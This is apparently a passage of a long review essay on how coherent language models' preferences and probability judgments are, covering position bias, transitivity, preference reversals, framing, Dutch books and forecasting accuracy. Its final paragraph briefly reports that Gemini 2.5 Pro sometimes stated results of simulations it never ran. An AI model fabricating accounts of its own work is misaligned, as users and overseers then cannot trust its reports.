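In their illustration, option a has a utility of 5, option b has a utility of 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. Without randomness, the model always picks the first option, even when that is a, the worse one. If the first option's utility also varies randomly by up to 0.4 in either direction, the model picks b 87.5% of the time when b is first and 37.5% of the time when it is second. Averaged over both orders, it picks b 62.5% of the time, which shows its preference for b.

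Yin and colleagues tested three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, on paint colours for a child's room and on job applicants' CVs. They used one pair of colours from each of four levels of quality, making 12 combinations of model and pair. At temperature 0, position decided at least 98% of the answers in all 12. At temperature 1, eight of the 12 showed a statistically significant preference for one colour, so it would have been a mistake in those cases to treat "always the first" or "always the second" as indifference. The researchers chose pairs in which neither colour won consistently, so the experiment shows that position can hide a preference but not how often it does.

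The favoured position also changed with the quality of the options. GPT-4o-mini tended to pick the first of two good colours and the second of two bad ones. If picking by position were just a way of expressing indifference, there would be no obvious reason for the position to depend on quality.

These findings count against Mazeika and colleagues' interpretation more than their procedure. They too sample at a temperature of 1 in both orders, which is close to what Yin and colleagues recommend, so they can detect some fragile preferences. But they can miss a preference when position has a strong effect. Suppose a model's score for x is one point above its score for y, and the option listed first gets five extra points. Without the position effect, the model would pick x 73% of the time. With it, the model picks x 99.8% of the time when x is first and 1.8% when it is second, an average of 50.8%.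 With 20 answers, a researcher would almost certainly see an even split and record indifference.

*DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting language models that judge other models' answers, avoids this problem by fitting a separate term for the effect of order and taking the ranking from the scores that remain. In the example, this would recover the one-point difference between x and y. But the method gives each judge a single order effect, so it might go wrong with a model like GPT-4o-mini, whose favoured position depends on what it is comparing.

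Another way to test the indifference interpretation is to let the model say that the options are equal. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models compare summaries of nearly equal length, written for newspaper articles. When the models had to pick one, reversing the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and the prompt layout. If the models had been indifferent, they should have answered "Equal" for many of these pairs once that answer was available.

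When the article was placed before the summaries, GPT-5-mini's reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but in another 26.4% it answered "Equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek V3.1's reversals rose from 53% to 70% in that layout, and it used "Equal" for only one of 1,200 pairs. The models usually favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article could change which summary won. This pattern looks more like a side effect of the layout than a deliberate way of expressing indifference.

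The interpretation had more support when the judges wrote an analysis of both summaries before comparing them on each criterion, such as fluency, and could answer "Equal". Disagreement between the two orders then fell by 44% to 65%, compared with judging each criterion without these changes. The judges called 51% to 67% of the pairs equal in both orders. It seems that models can often recognise a tie if they analyse the summaries first, but that a forced "A" is an unreliable sign of one. However, the judges were assessing the quality of summaries, not reporting their own preferences.

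Zarei and colleagues also looked for cycles in triples of summaries, counting only triples in which a judge had picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. Order effects were common, so only 117 to 365 of the 800 triples qualified, depending on the judge and layout. At most 1.7% of the qualifying triples contained a cycle.

### How the choice of test affects the verdict

Song and colleagues used two of Wasson and colleagues' three tests, the first test and the mixture test, and found far fewer violations. They asked ten Llama models to choose between gambles with slightly different prizes and odds, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 or an 8/24 chance of $4.75. With five sets of gambles and six ways of writing the numbers, they could apply each test 300 times across the ten models. They found one violation of the first test and ten of the mixture test.

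Part of the difference comes from what each study counted as a violation. Song and colleagues had 20 sampled answers for each pair, so they compared how well the answers were explained by a statistical model that required transitivity and one that allowed any probabilities. They counted a violation only if the answers were at least 3.16 times as probable under the unrestricted model. If neither model had that much of an advantage, they called the result inconclusive. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities directly, so they had no sampling error to allow for and counted even a tiny departure from the rule as a failure.

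Song and colleagues had reason to be cautious, since sampled answers can form cycles by chance. Research on people has had the same problem. Three of the five sets of gambles come from an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969 as evidence of intransitive preferences. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsider his data and argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity in individuals is still lacking.

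But Song and colleagues also combined the two option orders before testing, which makes a pass hard to interpret. In the combined data, a model that always picks the first gamble looks the same as one that picks at random. Both pass the mixture test easily, because an even mixture of any ranking and its reverse gives 50% for every pair. The mixture model explained the answers best in most cases, and consistently for models without chat training. Those models may have been switching between rankings, or their answers may have depended little on the gambles.

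A stricter test can reverse the verdict again. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use a rule called strong stochastic transitivity, which says that if a model usually picks x over y and y over z, it must pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. They asked seven models with public weights which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The models broke the rule more often than a single noisy ranking could explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

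"A single noisy ranking" has a narrow meaning here, because Chawla and colleagues assume that the noise is the same for every option. The Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues lets some utilities vary more than others. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 0.2, 0 and −0.1, and variances of 0.01, 0.01 and 1. The Thurstonian model predicts that x will be chosen over y 92% of the time and y over z 54% of the time, but x over z only 62% of the time. That violates strong stochastic transitivity, although the means form a single ranking. So the result doesn't rule out a fit like the one Mazeika and colleagues use.

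Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers come from several rankings. They fitted mixtures of up to five rankings and found that these often predicted unseen choices better than a single ranking did, especially for the car dilemmas and the half-lives. Wasson and colleagues found little support for mixtures, but they required an exact fit, while Chawla and colleagues only compared how well mixtures and single rankings predicted choices. Chawla and colleagues also combined answers from both option orders and four wordings, so some of the separate rankings may reflect how the researchers asked the questions.

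Chawla and colleagues compare a model with several rankings to a parliament whose members hold different values. That may describe some answers about whom to sacrifice, but the same pattern appeared in questions of fact. In two of the rankings they fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B, Denver was the third-largest of 50 American cities, and in the most heavily weighted ranking it was 41st. Denver is actually the country's 19th-largest city, so those rankings reflect confusion about its population rather than competing values.

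## Answers that change with the way a preference is asked about

Repeating a question shows how steady a model's answer is, but not whether the model would give the same ranking if asked another way. A model might choose one gamble over another every time and still put a lower price on the one it chose. It might also pick option A over option B, then switch to B after the researcher improves A. These answers would agree if they all came from one ranking.

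### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

The best-known preference reversals in people involve gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

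The expected values are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. The students chose one bet from each pair, and about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed their preference every time they had chosen the safe bet, asking for more money for the long shot. Few students made the opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but asking for more money for the safe bet.

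Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The prices fit this account. On average, students asked for $3.56 more than the expected value of the long shots and 7 cents less than that of the safe bets.

The students might also have been bargaining, since sellers often ask for more than a thing is worth to them. Lichtenstein and Slovic removed that motive in a smaller experiment, in which 14 students played for real money. A roulette wheel produced a counteroffer for each bet. If the counteroffer was at least as high as the student's asking price, the student sold the bet for the counteroffer, and otherwise played it. The asking price affected only whether the student sold, so students did best by asking what the bet was worth to them. They still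 chose the safe bet and put a higher price on the long shot in 32% of pairs, compared with 43% in the imaginary version. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had chosen a safe bet over a long shot three times. He had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550, and he said he was satisfied with all his choices and prices. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they report the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

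A preregistered experiment in 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 for preference reversals. It used 28 pairs of a safe bet and a long shot, plus eight pairs in which one gamble was better in every respect. The experimenter wrote the questions in three formats, ran each model at its lowest and highest reasoning settings, and asked each question ten times, which produced 25,920 answers.

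Suppose a model chooses the safe bet with frequency c and prices it above the long shot with frequency v. If we pair its choices and prices at random, the share of pairs that conflict is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

A model that chooses the safe bet 80% of the time and prices it higher 35% of the time has an inconsistency rate of 59%. These are the averages for the main format:

| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
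|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The total alone proves little, because a model that answered every question by flipping a coin would score 50%. The lower bound, which is the gap between c and v, avoids this problem because it would be zero for the coin flipper in the long run. If a model chooses the safe bet 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, at least 45% of the pairs must conflict, however the answers are matched.

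With only ten answers to each question, chance would raise the coin flipper's measured bound to about 17%, so the bounds in the table are probably somewhat too high. But the models chose the safe bet more often than they priced it higher, by 29 percentage points at the lowest setting and 20 at the highest. Random variation around a shared set of frequencies can't explain this gap, because it would produce errors equally in both directions.

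The bound does not rule out one kind of noise. If a model always chose the safe bet, but its erratic prices favoured that bet only 60% of the time, the bound would be 40%, even though most of its choices and most of its prices favoured the same bet.

The models were rarely inconsistent when one gamble was better in every respect, so they could evidently read and compare them. All four became more consistent with more reasoning, Claude the most and GPT-5.5 the least. However, each question went to a separate session, so no model could see its earlier choice when it named a price. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would contradict itself within one conversation, as the students did within one sitting. The models may also have learned the pattern from the many published discussions of these gambles.

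By the coherence standard, a reversal implies a cycle. Suppose a model prices the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4, but chooses the safe bet. Its prices imply that it prefers the long shot to $5 in cash and the $5 to the safe bet, while its choice shows that it prefers the safe bet to the long shot. A researcher could offer the model those three choices directly. If it takes the $5 over the long shot, its choices are transitive and the error was in its price for the long shot.

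Someone applying the ecological standard can sometimes tell which answer is faulty without this test. When two bets have equal expected values, either choice earns the same on average, but a model that bought long shots for more than they were worth would lose its user money, as people's reversals did in the trading experiments. On Sen's view, the researcher must also know whether the model took the request for a selling price as an invitation to bargain. Adding the counteroffer set by the roulette wheel to the prompt would settle that.

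### Prices for items and prices for offers

Developers are starting to build assistants that turn a customer's description of what she wants into dollar values and shop by them. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether these values are consistent with each other. They gave six models a short description of someone looking for a flight, an apartment or a hotel. They then asked the models either for the most this person would pay for one item, or how much the price of one offer would have to change for her to like it exactly as much as another.

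Suppose a model answers that she would pay up to $400 for flight x, which costs $300, and up to $450 for flight y, which costs $380. Flight x then leaves her $100 better off and flight y $70, so y would have to become $30 cheaper to match x. In general, if U is the most she would pay and p and q are the prices of x and y, the model's answer to the comparison should be

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

where a negative number means that y must get cheaper.

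Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times. The two methods disagreed by more than sampling error in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons, depending on the model. Most of these disagreements were about the size of the difference. The methods clearly favoured opposite offers in only one to six comparisons per model.

Counting disagreements is a poor way to judge which model is most consistent, because disagreements are harder to detect when answers are erratic. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest disagreements, but its hotel answers were further from any consistent set of values than any other model's. The best-fitting values differed from those answers by 45% of the average price. For flights and apartments, no model's average error was above about 6%.

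The standard itself may cause part of the problem with hotels. The rooms had half a star, 2.8 stars or five stars, and cost $100, $550 or $1,000 a night. The formula assumes that a dollar matters equally at every price, which is false for a traveller with a fixed budget. And if she would refuse both rooms, it isn't obvious what would make her indifferent between them.

The question about a single item also leaves out what else is for sale. Someone might value a trip at $2,000 but refuse to pay more than $350 for the flight, because another airline charges that. If the model interprets "the most she would pay" as this kind of limit, its answer depends partly on other sellers' prices, and the formula no longer applies. Stating the alternatives in both questions would remove the ambiguity.

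A researcher judging by success would ask real customers which answers match what they want. Ford and colleagues didn't, so we can't tell which kind of question serves customers better, or whether people would be more consistent than the AI.

Small errors can also add up. Ford and colleagues divided an improvement, such as a larger apartment, into 16 small steps. The sum of GPT-OSS 120B's answers for the steps differed from its direct answer by 36% of the price, compared with 8% for two steps. The researchers tried only four such divisions, and rounding each small answer might produce much of the gap.

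The direction of a preference seems to be more stable than its dollar value. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of models that make bookings, found that the format of the prompt changed how sharply models chose and the dollar values their choices implied, but not the direction of their preferences. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that paraphrasing the prompt also produced widely different estimates of what models would pay. These findings are a reason to be cautious about exact trade-offs, such as ten American lives for one Japanese life, even when a model's ranking is fairly clear.

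### Making one option better

A weaker requirement than agreement on prices is that improving an option shouldn't make a model less likely to choose it. Ajayi and colleagues tested this with "ladders" of seven statements. Each ladder had a statement from Mazeika and colleagues' list in the middle, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of it. The instructions gave the example of a generator whose quality ranges from poor to excellent.

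The test used 100 ladders and compared every step with the same 30 statements on other subjects, asking each question ten times in each order. This gives a sequence of seven frequencies, one for each step, for each ladder and comparison statement. A sequence passes if no frequency is lower than the one before it, and a model's score is the percentage of the 3,000 sequences that pass.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
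|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning greatly improved the GPT-5.4 models' scores but lowered GLM-4.5's. The gains may understate the effect of reasoning, because the GPT-5.4 models were limited to 150 or 200 output tokens when reasoning, compared with 3,000 for the other models in the table. Model size mattered less. GPT-5.4 did worse than its Mini version, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0% without reasoning.

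A sequence can fail this test by chance even when the model's true chance of picking the ladder statement rises at every step. Suppose that chance is 50% at one step and 55% at the next. In 20 independent answers to each question, the 55% step will get fewer picks than the 50% step about 32% of the time. Each sequence has six chances to fail. Ajayi and colleagues give 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% as an example of a sequence that passes. A model with exactly those true chances would pass only about 40% of the time.

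But the answers weren't independent. Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0, where a model mostly gives the same answer when it gets the same prompt. The frequencies therefore tend to be close to 0%, 50% or 100%, with much less sampling noise than the calculation assumes. However, the 20 answers contain little more information than two, one for each order. A tiny change in the model's scores can flip all ten answers in one order and lower the frequency from 100% to 50%. They describe a way to estimate how many failures noise could explain, but they don't report the result.

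The test also passes sequences that don't rise at all. If the comparison statement is about something far more important than a generator, every version of the generator will lose and the sequence will be flat. A model that always answers "A" also passes, with 50% at every step. Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed 80.1% of its sequences, but only 58.0% of its sequences had a statistically clear upward trend, so at least 22% passed without one. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning passed only 25.3%, even though 86.1% of its sequences had a clear upward trend. It was evidently responding to the improvements, but with dips along the way. The score therefore depends partly on how often a model's choices are close enough to vary. A version of GLM-4.5 without chat training had the lowest score, 10.1%. Its answers came from token probabilities, which almost never tie, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure.

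Ajayi and colleagues found the most failures in religion and personal freedom, and they argue that noise would have spread failures evenly across subjects. This is weak evidence against noise, since only one ladder is about religion and three are about personal freedom.

Another worry is that the ladders reflect values other than the tested models' own. Ajayi and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to vet them, keeping only the 100 out of 146 that it ranked exactly as intended and that passed two other checks. Of those, 29 are about American politics and policy, where people often disagree about whether a stronger measure is better. But when Ajayi and colleagues asked the tested models to compare the steps of each ladder directly, the models picked the higher step about 97% of the time. So when a model picks a higher step less often than a lower one against some other statement, this usually conflicts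 with its own direct choices, regardless of GPT-5.5's ranking. Because of the vetting, though, the scores may not apply to more contested improvements.

Even a real dip needn't violate an axiom. If a model picks the ordinary generator over a kayak 90% of the time and the excellent one over the kayak 80% of the time, it still prefers both generators to the kayak. Its majority choices would form a cycle only if it usually chose the kayak over the excellent generator but the ordinary generator over the kayak. The ladder test is closer to strong stochastic transitivity, which even a single noisy ranking can violate if some utilities vary more than others. An ecological judge would care more about whether the assistant serves a user who needs a generator. An assistant that is less likely to pick a generator when the generator is better serves that user badly, even if its majority choice stays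 the same.

Someone who shares Sen's view would ask whether the improvement changed anything else. The prompt asks which "implied state of the world" the model prefers, and a more generous relief programme may imply a worse disaster, which could make it reasonable to prefer the smaller programme. But this doesn't explain most of the dips, because comparing two programmes directly carries the same implication, and in those comparisons the model nearly always picks the higher step.

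### Wordings that are logically equivalent

A change of wording can carry an implication even when the facts stay the same. Psychologists call it a framing effect when equivalent descriptions lead to different decisions. For example, people rate ground beef more highly when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat". Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman thought that any theory of rational choice must rule out such effects. This requirement is a coherence norm that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms take for granted, since they apply to preferences between outcomes and gambles, not between descriptions of them.

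Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that the requirement to respond the same way to equivalent descriptions relies on the wrong kind of equivalence. "75% lean" and "25% fat" are logically equivalent, because each is true exactly when the other is, but a speaker's choice between them may be informative. They argue that responding differently to two descriptions is a mistake only if the descriptions are information equivalent, meaning that a listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from which one the speaker chose.

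In one of their experiments, people rolled a die that had either one black side and five white ones, or the reverse. When black and white had each come up three times, 83% of people described the result by the number of blacks if black was the rare colour on the die, but only 36% did if it was the common one. Suppose a listener thinks the two kinds of die are equally likely. On hearing "black came up three times out of six", she should put the chance that black is the rare colour at

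0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) ≈ 70%

If she hears about the whites instead, she should put it at about 21%. The two sentences report the same rolls but justify different beliefs about the die. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, point out that this happens whenever speakers are more likely to use a description when some condition holds than when it doesn't.

Similarly, a shopper who reads "25% fat" may reasonably suspect that the beef is fattier than usual. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of inference as an alternative to the traditional view that "lean" simply has nicer associations. Speakers' choice of words also reveals their opinions. In another experiment by Sher and McKenzie, people were much more likely to report the success rate of an impressive research team than that of an incompetent team with the same rate.

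It is less clear whether this explains framing effects in choices about risk. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. But when the description says that 400 people will die under the first programme, most prefer the gamble. Sher and McKenzie asked people which programme they preferred and then had them describe both to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. So describing the certain programme by the lives it saves hints that the speaker favours it. Sher and McKenzie treat this result as preliminary, partly because people tended to describe the gamble by both lives saved and deaths, which the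 original problem does not do.

Language models learn from text whose writers chose their words in these ways, so we should expect them to pick up such hints. Framing can change their answers a great deal. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), switching between two logically equivalent prompts raised the share of answers choosing option B from 4.3% to 68.8%, across 3,280 answers. The experiment used only one wording of each prompt, so other wordings might produce a much smaller effect.

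If a model uses the wording of a question as a clue, giving it other relevant facts should make the wording matter less. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models that could open cards with further details before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. Across 18 combinations of model and card limit, the gap between the gain and loss wordings remained in ten and fell below the study's threshold of ten percentage points in two. The other six results were inconclusive. Even the smaller gaps are hard to interpret, because most of the details counted against the gamble and may have pushed the models toward the safe option. The gaps that remained are some evidence that the models weren't just drawing sensible inferences from the wording. But all six models answered without reasoning, and the study cites 2026 work by Ge and colleagues that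 found reasoning models were largely insensitive to such wordings.

If Sher and McKenzie are right, a defender of coherence can count a framing effect as a violation only after showing that the wordings are information equivalent. By an ecological standard, whether a model should respond to the wording depends on who chose it. A patient's assistant is right to take the hint when a careful doctor describes a treatment by its survival rate, but not when the manufacturer does. Sen would want to know what the model believes about the speaker, which the two answers alone can't show.

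A researcher can often remove the hint that the wording gives. She can tell the model that a coin toss decided the wording, or she can state both that 200 people will be saved and that 400 will die. If a model believes the coin toss decided the wording and still changes its choice when the wording changes, the speaker's choice of words can't justify the change.

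## Whether incoherence costs an AI anything

A model may still contradict itself after a researcher has removed every hint from the wording. Many defenders of coherence would expect the model to lose something as a result, but Arkes and colleagues would expect a loss only in environments that penalize the inconsistency. Researchers have mostly tested these predictions on probabilities rather than preferences, because they can compare a forecast both with the model's other forecasts and with what happens.

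### Betting against stated probabilities

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti imagined an agent that treats its probabilities as prices. If it gives rain a 40% chance, it will buy or sell, for 40 cents, a claim that pays $1 if it rains. In 1937 he proved that a finite set of such probabilities fits some probability distribution if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent, which is a set of bets that guarantees it a loss. So searching for a Dutch book tests all the rules of probability at once, without waiting for the events to happen.

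Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied this test to forecasts of stock returns, which they measured in standard deviations of the stock's recent returns. In one particularly incoherent case, a model gave these probabilities for the next day:

| Return | Probability |
|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 40.00% |
| Between 0 and 1 | 38.33% |
| Between −1 and 1 | 81.67% |

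The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to only 78.33%. A trader can buy a $1 claim on each narrow range, for 78.33 cents in total, and sell a $1 claim on the wide range for 81.67 cents. If the return lands in the wide range, he collects $1 and pays out $1; otherwise, all three claims are worthless. He keeps 3.34 cents either way, or about 1.11 cents per claim.

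Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit a trader can guarantee per claim:

profit = max over b of min over ω of Σ bᵢ·(Eᵢ(ω) − pᵢ), with |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and Eᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 if it doesn't. The trader buys bᵢ claims on event i, or sells them if bᵢ is negative, and chooses the bets that maximize his worst-case profit.

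The same number measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. It is the smallest x for which changing each probability by at most x can make the forecasts coherent. In the example, raising the probabilities of the two narrow ranges by about 1.11 points each and lowering that of the wide range by the same amount makes them coherent.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Zhu and Griffiths reported in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) that models' probability judgments deviate from the rules of probability in systematic ways that resemble people's errors. Andrews and Sarkar later measured how much this incoherence varies between 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6.

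They gave each model a stock's returns for the previous 60 days and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. They then asked for the probability of each of the 14 events formed by combining one, two or three of the ranges. They asked each question in a separate session, as if different users were asking. They repeated this for 100 stock-days, each a particular stock on a particular date in late 2025.

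OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with an average guaranteed profit against it of 0.2 cents per claim. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 19.9 cents. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores (the average squared error of the forecasts, where lower is better) ranging from 0.197 to 0.216.

The models' accuracy probably falls in a narrow range mainly because daily stock returns are so hard to predict that a better forecaster can do only slightly better than the others. If returns fell into the four ranges 13%, 37%, 37% and 13% of the time, a forecaster who knew only these frequencies would score about 0.198, nearly the same as the best model. One who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25.

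GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence depended heavily on what else was in the prompt. The guaranteed profit fell almost to the level that rounding would produce when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one prompt, and rose when they added a news headline about the company. The incoherence mostly didn't come from random variation, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

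Irrelevant details could increase incoherence about tenfold. In these trials, every question came with a short note from the person asking, and one of the largest increases came from a note saying that the asker's gut feeling was around 70%. Such a note could cause incoherence by pulling the model's answers toward 70%. Suppose a model would otherwise give an event 40% and its opposite 60%, but moves each answer a tenth of the way toward 70%. The answers become 43% and 61%, which add up to 104%. A trader who sells the model a $1 claim on each at those prices collects $1.04 and pays out $1, making 2 cents per claim.

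The model's incoherence is partly defensible in this case, because the two sessions contain different evidence. One asker has a hunch that the event will happen, and the other that it won't. But incoherence also increased with notes that contain no evidence about the stock, such as that the asker had drunk coffee or that a phone battery was at 70%.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a reason to expect that even a model that predicts text perfectly will sometimes give different answers in different sessions. Suppose half the writers in its training data assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it wrote 60% of the formal texts but only 40% of the casual ones. The model will then give the claim a probability of 60% when someone asks formally and 40% when someone asks casually. If it trades at those prices, someone can buy a $1 bet on the claim from it for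 40 cents and sell it back for 60, making 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model has correctly learned who writes in which style. Later training as an assistant might help, if it rewards giving the same answer in both styles.

### Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

In Andrews and Sarkar's study, the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. This looks like good evidence for the coherence view. By contrast, the correlation was zero among economists who answered questions about PSA tests.

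But several of the models learned from data more recent than the forecasts, which may include some of the results. A model that had memorized those results would be both accurate and coherent. A more capable model may also be better at both forecasting and keeping its answers consistent, without either ability causing the other.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions about events that took place after the models' training data ended. Some questions came from prediction markets and others were based on news articles. They checked the forecasts against ten rules of probability and correlated each forecaster's violations with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

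| Measure | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on the MMLU exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The first row shows the strongest link, but with ten rules and two sets of questions, some correlations would be high by chance. Violations of all ten rules together predicted accuracy only slightly better than errors on a general exam did. On a second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical tests, the correlations for all ten rules were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66. So measuring consistency probably gives some information about forecasting skill that an exam score doesn't, but much of the link could come from general capability.

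Coherence itself may not make forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program to put several related questions to GPT-4o-mini and adjust the answers so that no one could make a sure profit by betting against them. The forecasts became more consistent with the rules the program enforced, but they didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent with other rules.

This only appears to conflict with a theorem in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), which generalises the earlier example of the incoherent weather forecasts. The theorem guarantees that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower total error whatever happens, but individual forecasts in that set can still be less accurate. Suppose a model gives rain 50% and no rain 60%, and a repair changes these to 45% and 55%. If it rains, the total squared error falls from 0.61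 to 0.605, but the error on the rain forecast rises from 0.25 to about 0.30, so someone who asked only about rain gets a worse answer.

The guaranteed gain in accuracy is also small when the incoherence is small, because it grows with the square of the inconsistency, while a trader's profit grows in proportion to it. Repairing the three stock forecasts, which would let a trader earn 1.11 cents per claim, is guaranteed to improve their average Brier score by only about 0.0001. For Mistral Small 3.2, the guaranteed improvement across all 14 events is at least 0.0028 and could be several times larger. Incoherence may therefore explain part of the inaccuracy of the least coherent models, but almost none of it for a model like GPT-OSS-120B.

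Training for accuracy, however, does seem to improve coherence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the outcomes of forecasting questions, with no reward for consistency. On Paleka and colleagues' checks, its violations fell by 15% on the arbitrage measure and by 75% for the rule about "A and B", but rose for the rule about negations. Together with the failed repair, this suggests that coherence is more a sign of good forecasting than a cause of it.

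The same may be true of people. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) found in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* that more coherent people were more accurate. They explain this with a model in which people estimate a probability by imagining examples. Someone who imagines only five days might see rain on three, then imagine five more and see no rain on three. She would give both rain and no rain a 60% chance. With hundreds of imagined days, her estimates would be more accurate and would also come closer to adding up to 100%. The model can also account for earlier studies that found no link between coherence and accuracy.

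Coherence can still be useful as a sign of accuracy. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* cites evidence that combined human forecasts are more accurate when the coherent ones get more weight. A company choosing between models to answer questions about 2040 could use coherence in the same way, since it can't yet check the answers.

Training a model on coherence alone would be riskier. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks. Dragonevskiy ran into this problem when training small models against a simulated trader. The models' exploitability on negations fell about a hundredfold, but half the training runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a penalty for poor calibration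 fixed this without reducing accuracy on other tasks. In a 7-billion-parameter model, though, near-zero incoherence came with near-total confidence on most questions, so overconfidence partly explained its good score.

### Changing beliefs as evidence arrives

Probabilities can be coherent at every moment and still change in an exploitable way. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024) restates the classic result that an agent is open to a Dutch book over time if it doesn't update its probabilities by Bayes' rule.

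Suppose a model gives a storm a 50% chance of reaching land, and says that if it does, the chance of a flood is 60%. But once someone tells it that the storm has landed, it gives the flood 80%. A trader can make two trades before the storm arrives:

- He pays the model 60 cents for a claim to $1 if there is a flood, with a refund if the storm misses.
- He sells the model, for 10 cents, a claim to 20 cents if the storm lands.

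He gains 10 cents whether or not the storm lands. If it misses, he keeps the 10 cents. If it lands, he loses 10 cents on the second trade, but the model buys back the flood claim for 80 cents, 20 cents more than he paid.

To set this up against a person, the trader would have to guess how she would react to the news. With a language model, he can open another session, tell it that the storm has landed, and see what probability it gives.

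An AI that updates its beliefs poorly can also do worse at a task when nobody is trying to exploit it. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models play Twenty Questions, with an animal as the hidden answer. After each reply, the model judged how well every candidate animal fitted all the replies so far. They compared each model with an ideal player that used Bayes' rule to combine the model's own judgments about single replies. Both players therefore relied on the same knowledge of animals, though each chose its own questions. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the right animal was at least 30 percentage points below the ideal player's.

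The gap was just as large in a second game, in which the models had to identify invented proteins from experimental results. The prompt contained all the probabilities they needed. With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal player on the simple version. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that a harder version required simulation, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it hadn't run. With Python, it did nearly as well as the ideal player.

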